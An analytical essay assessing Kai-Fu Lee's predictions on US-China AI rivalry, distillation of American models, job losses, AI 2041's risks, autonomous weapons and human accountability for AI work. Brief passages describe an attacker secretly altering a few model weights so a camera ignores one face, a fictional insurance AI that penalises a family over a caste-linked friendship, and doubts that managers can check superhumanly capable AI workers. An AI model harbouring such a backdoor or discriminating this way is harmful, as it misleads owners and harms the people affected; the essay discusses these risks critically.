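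The 2018 review cited a semiconductor fund as evidence that Chinese state plans often disappoint. Analysts put the fund at $150 billion, but it had invested only $12 billion in four years. Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. Advanced chips later became what Chinese AI developers most lacked.

Lee's talk to the Council, six weeks before the review, comes closest to a reply. In it he made concessions about breakthroughs and state plans. He thought a new breakthrough was possible in the next ten years but would not say how probable. Not calling one likely was a bad misjudgement, though plenty of AI researchers in 2018 would have made it too.

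His argument about implementation has held up better. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, Shen (2026) reports that experts think China is ahead in the AI people use day to day, while its laboratories trail closely behind OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of the 2026 Stanford AI Index, the United States leads in notable models, 50 to 30, and China leads in research publications and robots. This is fairly close to the division of strengths Lee described in 2018, except that research has mattered far more than he expected.

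### Is it a race?

In his last chapter, Lee warns against treating AI as an arms race and says AI's value "lies not in destruction but in creation". He told the Council that the Chinese and American internet industries were "parallel universes", so a Chinese company selling to Chinese customers took nothing from an American one.

Readers mostly took the book to be about a race between the two countries. *The Economist* headlined its coverage "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail", and IEEE Spectrum called the book "something of a bait and switch" because its first half presents AI as a battle between the two countries before Lee turns to his real concerns. Lee was partly responsible for this impression, since the title includes "superpowers" and "new world order", and he writes that other countries "will be left to pick up the scraps" (quoted in Fortune, 2018). Zwetsloot and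 colleagues thought his warnings came too late in the book to undo that impression, and worried that exaggerating China's strength would make the rivalry worse.

Even people who see a competition now tend to divide it into several races. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology other countries adopt. A country can lead in one and trail in another, much as in Lee's four waves. Other work, including the essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), rejects the race framing altogether.

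### How far behind is China?

Since ChatGPT's release, Lee has usually described the gap between the two countries in months. In mid-2024 he said that China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment". By March 2025 he thought it had come and called it China's "DeepSeek moment", as Liang and Li reported from a forum in Beijing. That January, DeepSeek had released a reasoning model that the company said cost less to develop than Western rivals and used less advanced chips.

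The same month, Lee told Reuters that China had previously been six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now probably three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas, such as the software engineering that makes computing systems run efficiently. The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US to three months* (2025) reports that he attributed the change to companies like DeepSeek working out how to get more from their chips and algorithms.

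In November 2026, Lee said China's open-weight models were six to 12 months behind those of the biggest American companies, according to *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article presents this as China quickly catching up, but the gap is at least twice the three months he estimated in 2025. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one applied only to some technologies. Still, they don't support the idea that the gap has been steadily closing.

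The research group Epoch AI has independently estimated how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, using an index that combines many tests of ability into one score. It measures the lag as the time since the best American models scored as well as the best Chinese ones do now. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. Lee's recollection of a six-to-nine-month lag before DeepSeek fits this well, and the average also falls within his latest range.

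A more recent comparison suggests he may now be too pessimistic. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That comparison is not limited to Chinese models and predates the American releases of the summer and autumn. Ahmed (2026) later warned, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of a lag of up to nine months as the United States tightens its restrictions.

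Other measures make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which DW described as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. These findings can all be true, because even a 2.7% lead might take half a year to close, and a model that matches another on well-known tests may still do worse at unfamiliar work.

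Lee's estimate deserves some extra weight because 01.AI would gain more if he said that Chinese models had caught up.

### What Lee thinks Americans misunderstand

In the same November interview Lee named three American misconceptions about Chinese AI companies. On each he has a point, but he overstates it.

Lee said Americans wrongly suppose that Chinese AI companies are trying above all to reach AGI first. "Chinese companies are born to make money," he said, comparing DeepSeek with Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance, whose business models people had also doubted. Those three are among the great successes, and plenty of Chinese start-ups never found a way to make money. DeepSeek is also an odd example because its founder's hedge fund financed its first years, which spared it the usual pressure from investors. In an interview translated in November 2024 and quoted in a slide deck by the investment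 firm BOND, DeepSeek said it wanted China to become "a contributor instead of freeriding" on other countries' innovations. Lee's claim describes most of the industry, including his own company, better than it describes DeepSeek, which had led him to change his estimate of the gap between the US and China.

Lee also thinks it is a mistake to see China's open-weight models as an organised government effort to compete with America. He said that market competition explains them, and that Chinese AI companies are "venture funded just like the American companies". But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and that Xi Jinping called that year for an "independent, controllable" base of AI hardware and software. This is good evidence that the state is heavily involved in the industry, but weaker evidence that it is behind the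 open models, since an investor can hold a stake without deciding whether the company publishes its models. A newcomer with little money for marketing also has its own reasons to give a model away. Still, Lee's answer is in tension with his book, which credited Beijing with changing a whole industry's behaviour simply by setting a tone. His own company had also agreed to take state-backed money about two weeks before he made these remarks.

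Lee also denied that American export controls are the main reason Chinese companies use less computing power. He said they are naturally more frugal because their priorities are different. The best evidence against this is his own statements. In 2025 he called the controls a "double edged sword" that caused short-term trouble but forced Chinese companies to innovate, according to The Standard. Even in the November interview he said the restrictions had shaped the companies' strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources. Chinese start-ups may well have been thrifty anyway. But it is hard to know how many of the best chips they would have bought if they could, and Kahl's figures on computing power suggest a shortage much larger than thrift would explain.

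### How much Chinese models owe to American ones

Lee's three points leave out another possible explanation for China's progress: distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train a "student" model to produce similar answers. This training doesn't use the teacher's parameters or give the student all of the teacher's abilities, but it can cheaply give the student particular skills.

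Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents to see how common this is, and AsiaOne published the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers later described a more systematic version for other languages. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

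Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026). In September American authorities named six companies and alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data extracted from Claude Fable 5, the model K3 was said to rival. If that is right, K3's benchmark results are poor evidence that Moonshot could have matched Claude on its own.

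People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an obvious interest in their version. The documents establish that distillation is widespread in China, but they cannot show how large the gap would be without it.

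Lee's account of DeepSeek is closer to the developers' view. In March 2025 he praised the company for working out how to train a reasoning model and publishing the method, which takes engineering skill whatever data went into the model. But a company that relies on a teacher model has to wait for that model to improve. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Lee made a similar concession in November 2026, when he said it was reasonable to doubt China's ability to produce a breakthrough and that the United States was "way ahead" in this respect.

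## What does Lee expect AI to do to jobs, and which dangers does he stress?

In the second half of *AI Superpowers*, Lee turns from competition between countries to what he considers the real crisis, the effect of AI on work everywhere. He estimates that AI will be technically able to do 40 to 50% of American jobs within ten to twenty years. This is an estimate of what AI could do, not of how many people will lose their jobs, though Lee has sometimes worded it like a forecast of mass unemployment.

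### How the book reaches its estimate

The estimate concerns what machines could do. It differs from displacement, which counts the jobs people actually lose to AI, and from net unemployment, which also accounts for the new jobs those people find.

Lee adds two figures in Quartz's *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, an extract from the book. He puts "one-to-one replacement", in which a machine takes over a particular person's work, at 38% of jobs, the same figure the consultancy PwC had published in 2017. He then adds about 10% for "ground-up disruption", in which a new kind of company makes the old jobs unnecessary. For example, Sinovation had invested in a lending app that used data from the borrower's phone to decide on a loan in about two seconds. The app did not replace any particular loan officer, but if such apps spread, banks would need very few loan officers.

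Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that other estimates ran from 9% to about 46%, and he preferred the higher ones because most studies counted only one-to-one replacement. His criticism was reasonable, but the extra 10% is hard to check because it depends on companies that mostly didn't exist yet.

Lee expected actual losses to be lower. He wrote that regulation, social friction and "plain old inertia" would slow them, and that new jobs would offset some of the rest. The book suggests that these forces could reduce net unemployment to 20–25%, or even 10%. A review in Strategic Finance missed this distinction and compared the 40–50% with American unemployment in 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, when it was 24.9%. Even Lee's 20–25% would roughly match that rate. Lee added to the confusion when he wrote, in *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, that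 "roughly half of all jobs will disappear in the next decade".

People who keep their jobs may suffer too, because displaced workers will compete for those jobs and push wages down. According to AI and Faith's review of *AI Superpowers*, Lee cites a study by the consultancy Bain estimating that AI would affect 80% of workers, counting both lost jobs and lower wages.

In *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, a 2018 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Lee answered the usual objection that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. He replied that only the steam engine, electricity and information technology had changed hundreds of kinds of work at once. Steam and electricity created jobs partly by splitting a craftsman's work into simple tasks for dozens of factory workers, but economists often blame information technology for lost factory jobs and wider inequality. Lee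 also thought AI would spread within a generation, leaving people less time to invent new work. His argument about speed is stronger, because three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Which jobs, and what to do for the people who lose them

Lee sorts office jobs by how much creativity or strategy they need and how much they depend on contact with people. An insurance adjuster is exposed on both counts, because the job involves assessing claims in much the same way each time and customers don't much care who does it. A social worker is safe because each case differs and the client has to trust someone. Doctors fall in between. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee imagined a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis and a less expensively trained carer explains it, listens and reassures. In the book, he sorts manual jobs by how much dexterity they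 need and how predictable the surroundings are, which makes a hairdresser safer than a dishwasher.

Lee hoped that caring jobs would absorb many of the people whom AI displaced. For the rest he proposed a "social investment stipend", a government salary for people who do one of three things:

- Care work, such as looking after young children, ageing parents or a disabled friend.
- Community service, such as running after-school programmes or recording older people's memories.
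- Education, from job training to classes that turn a hobby into a career.

He preferred this to a universal basic income, which would pay everyone unconditionally. He called basic income a "painkiller" because it replaces wages but not the sense of purpose many people get from work. He feared depression, drug abuse and suicide among people who had money but nothing to do. During treatment for advanced lymphoma, diagnosed in 2013, he had come to believe that he had valued work too highly and his family too little. He conceded that some form of guaranteed income might still be necessary.

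Lee left the size of the stipend open. Paying $30,000 a year to a tenth of American workers would cost roughly $480 billion annually. He told WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018) that taxing the "ultra rich" would be the easiest way to redistribute income. A basic income would cost more but be much simpler to run, because officials would not have to decide whose care counts as work or check that it was provided.

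### How the forecast has changed

Lee has given several forecasts of how many jobs AI will replace, with different deadlines. In 2017 he told CNBC that AI would probably replace 50% of human jobs, and later said this would take ten years. In January 2019 he told *60 Minutes* that AI would displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years, according to BigDATAwire (2019). That moved the deadline from 2027 to 2034.

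In March 2024, Lee told an editor that his 2017 forecast was "actually uncannily accurate" (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). He said generative AI had persuaded other people to accept his view of the pace, but their agreement doesn't show that jobs are disappearing at that pace. On 2 December 2026, he called 40% "a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had advanced faster than he predicted. *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) gives no new figure or date.

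The job market of 2026 doesn't appear to have lost anything close to half its jobs. American unemployment was 4.0% in November, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 60,000 a year in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs. The count could be too high or too low, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or stop hiring without announcing it.

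The forecast for 2027 therefore looks badly wrong if Lee meant jobs that people actually lose. The one for 2034 has more than seven years left, and low unemployment today says little about it:

- The unemployment rate leaves out people who lost a job to AI and found another, even a worse one. American employers lay off around 20 million people in an ordinary year, and most of them find other work.
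- Companies take time to reorganise around a new technology. Lee said in December that most chief executives still treat AI as a piece of software for the IT department to install.

Still, for Lee's forecast to come true, AI would have to displace 40% of American jobs by 2034. That means removing about eight million jobs a year from now on, more than a hundred times the rate in Goldman's count.

The consultancy McKinsey expects smaller job losses than Lee does. According to Ganglani, its September 2026 report projects that the American economy will lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create about 41 million. The losses are between a fifth and a quarter of today's jobs, around half the share Lee predicts. About 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and only about one in seven displaced workers will have a smooth path to a new job. If McKinsey is right, Lee's number is too high,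 but his worry about people stranded between jobs is reasonable.

Experts still disagree about how AI will affect jobs. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment divides them into the "alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar work within about a decade, the "patient", who expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited", who think AI will create more opportunities for workers than it removes. Lee belongs with the alarmed, though the data available in 2026 don't yet rule out any of these views.

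Lee's remedy has become simpler. In December he proposed that governments tax the wealth AI creates and give the money to displaced workers. He admitted that poor countries "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax". This leaves a serious gap in a plan for a worldwide problem, especially if the profits are concentrated in two countries, as his book predicted.

### The safe list, and whether AI can create

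Lee now says the work most at risk is "pretty much left brain things", including analysis, brainstorming and strategy. In 2018 he considered strategy safe. He told the Council that AI could not do strategic work because it could handle only one domain at a time, and his Wall Street Journal essay named chief executives among the safe jobs. The slides of a 2020 talk, *The Era of AI*, still marked chief executives, economists, scientists and artists "SAFE".

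He has changed his mind less about creativity. In 2018 he argued that AI could not create because people had to set its goals, and that it would not invent a new drug or a new style of painting. In August 2026 he said that AI still had no "right brain", his term for intuition and creative vision. According to Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), he said, for example, that no AI model could have come up with the iPhone, the reusable rocket or ChatGPT.

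The 2018 version of Lee's view is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. Finding something new that experts had missed for decades is creative by any ordinary standard. The evidence from drug research is less clear, but by 2025 Insilico Medicine had reported a small, promising trial of a drug whose molecule it had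 designed with generative AI.

Lee may be right about a narrower claim, that AI is still worse at choosing what to attempt. People had already posed these problems, and an exact standard existed for a correct answer. Nobody had posed the iPhone as a problem, and no proof could show beforehand that people would want one. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, made a related point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is mathematicians' real goal. But most people in creative jobs work to a brief from someone else, so this weakness in AI would protect fewer of them than Lee's safe list implied.

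Lee's career advice has moved towards manual work, though he still recommends work built on trust, such as nursing and teaching, much as he did in 2018. He told reporters in August that people should avoid any data-rich field and consider open-ended trades such as plumbing, where every house is different. Such work would be harder for AI to replace for the next five to ten years, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026).

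### The risks in *AI 2041*

Lee wrote *AI 2041* (2021) with Chen Qiufan, a Chinese science fiction novelist. Each of its ten chapters has a story by Chen set in 2041, followed by Lee's essay explaining the technology and its risks. The book is part of an effort to offset apocalyptic accounts of AI with more hopeful ones, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *AI’s Threats to Jobs and Human Happiness Are Very Real* (2022). Lee joked to Fortune (2021) that it was almost a constructive version of *Black Mirror*, the dark television series about technology.

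The first story shows how an AI system can discriminate without anyone intending it. A family in Mumbai buys insurance from a company whose AI adjusts the premium according to how they live. The premium goes up when the teenage daughter grows close to a boy from a low caste. Nobody told the system about caste. Its objective was to reduce expected claims, and it had learned that people connected with poorer groups tend to have worse health, so it discouraged the friendship. Removing caste from the data would not help much, because the system can infer it from names, addresses and friends.

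In a story set in Lagos, a young man takes a job making a deepfake, a forged video that looks real. Lee's essay explains a method that trains two neural networks against each other. One produces fake images, the other tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Lasting detection is difficult because a forger can use a better detector to train a network that makes better fakes.

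Another story takes place on an island in Qatar, where guests give all their data to an AI system that tries to make them happy. Lee thinks privacy involves trade-offs. He told the Council that as a cancer patient he would gladly donate his medical records, but not his family photographs. The book describes one technical compromise, federated learning, which trains a model on people's own devices and sends back only changes to the model. Lee called Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, "obviously the wrong answer", though he was glad Europe had tried because other governments could learn from its mistakes. He doubted that the United Nations could govern AI and expected countries to copy whatever worked elsewhere.

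In that talk, Lee ranked security as his second-biggest concern, after jobs and ahead of privacy. A hacker who breaks into an ordinary computer usually leaves a program behind. But a deep learning model is a huge array of numbers that changes as it learns, so an attacker could alter a few of them to make a camera ignore one face, and the owner might never notice. Someone who took over a fleet of driverless cars could use them as weapons.

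### Autonomous weapons

Lee warns most strongly about weapons that find, select and kill people without a human decision. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, an essay published in The Atlantic on the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks (2021), he ranks them with gunpowder and nuclear arms. He also asks what terrorists could do if they no longer needed anyone willing to die.

His argument rests largely on cost. He wrote that an experienced hobbyist could build an autonomous killer drone for less than $1,000, and that 10,000 drones, enough to devastate half a city, might cost as little as $10 million. Attackers could combine them with face recognition to hunt one person or a whole ethnic group. Deterrence has helped to prevent nuclear war, but it works only if the victim knows whom to strike back at, and a drone swarm may be hard to trace.

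Lee considered requiring a human to approve each killing, banning the weapons, and regulating them, but he saw problems with all three remedies. Human approval would remove the speed that makes the weapons valuable, and an army could easily evade the rule.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, discussed a ban on them in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. According to a summary by Rodriguez, he thinks a total ban is unlikely and puts more hope in "circuit breakers" to stop machines from escalating a conflict. Rivals would find it hard to trust a ban because a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to doubt that governments will agree to a full ban, but neither a treaty nor a circuit breaker would bind the terrorists Lee worries about.

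### Superintelligence and loss of control

Lee was much less worried that AI would escape human control. According to an early column on the Sinovation Ventures website, there was "no danger" of AI taking over, because each system mastered a single domain and stayed "strictly under human control". In 2018 he thought AGI was decades or centuries away and that people might never build it. He told the Council that many of those who feared machines taking over were not AI experts, and that he was "pretty confident" AI would not reach human intelligence within twenty years.

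*AI 2041* presents much the same view. Lee thought AGI would need perhaps a dozen more breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, in areas such as creativity, strategic thinking and reasoning. Because he had counted only one so far, he did not expect a dozen more within twenty years.

Lee's argument that people will keep control of AI depended on AI staying narrow, and the events described above have undermined it. Large language models work across many domains, agents act on their own for long stretches, and Lee himself now counts strategy among the things AI does well. He has revised his jobs forecast in response. These developments don't prove that people will lose control, but his old argument no longer gives a reason to think they won't.

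Neither Beijing Daily nor Ganglani quotes Lee on extinction or on AI escaping control. In December 2026, Lee said AI's "fatal" weakness was that it "can't take accountability".

### Who answers for the work

Lee argues that nobody can punish an AI system in a way that matters to it. "What are you going to do? Unplug the machine or remove the software?" he asked. He concludes that every consequential task needs a person to direct the AI and answer for the result to managers, the board and shareholders. He expects this to become the most important kind of job in a company. In September he told a trade fair that AI could help managers spot risks and weigh evidence, but that people had to make the final judgement, IT Home reported. In 2022 he had predicted similar jobs for engineers, "analytical architect roles" for people who manage AI, according to NAB Amplify.

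The rule is sensible because a person whose job is at stake has a reason to check the work, and customers know whom to blame, but being responsible for work doesn't make someone able to supervise it. Lee also tells companies that they could add "10,000 AI workers, each with IQ 300". Spending one minute a day on each would take almost 167 hours, or about 21 managers working eight-hour days. If the workers were really that clever, those managers might not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one that looked good.

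The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a version of this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame despite having little control over it. Lee's accountable manager could end up in that position. Companies could avoid this by giving AI only as much work as people can properly check, but they would lose much of the speed they are paying for. Lee raised the same concern about speed in 2021 when he discussed requiring human approval for autonomous weapons.
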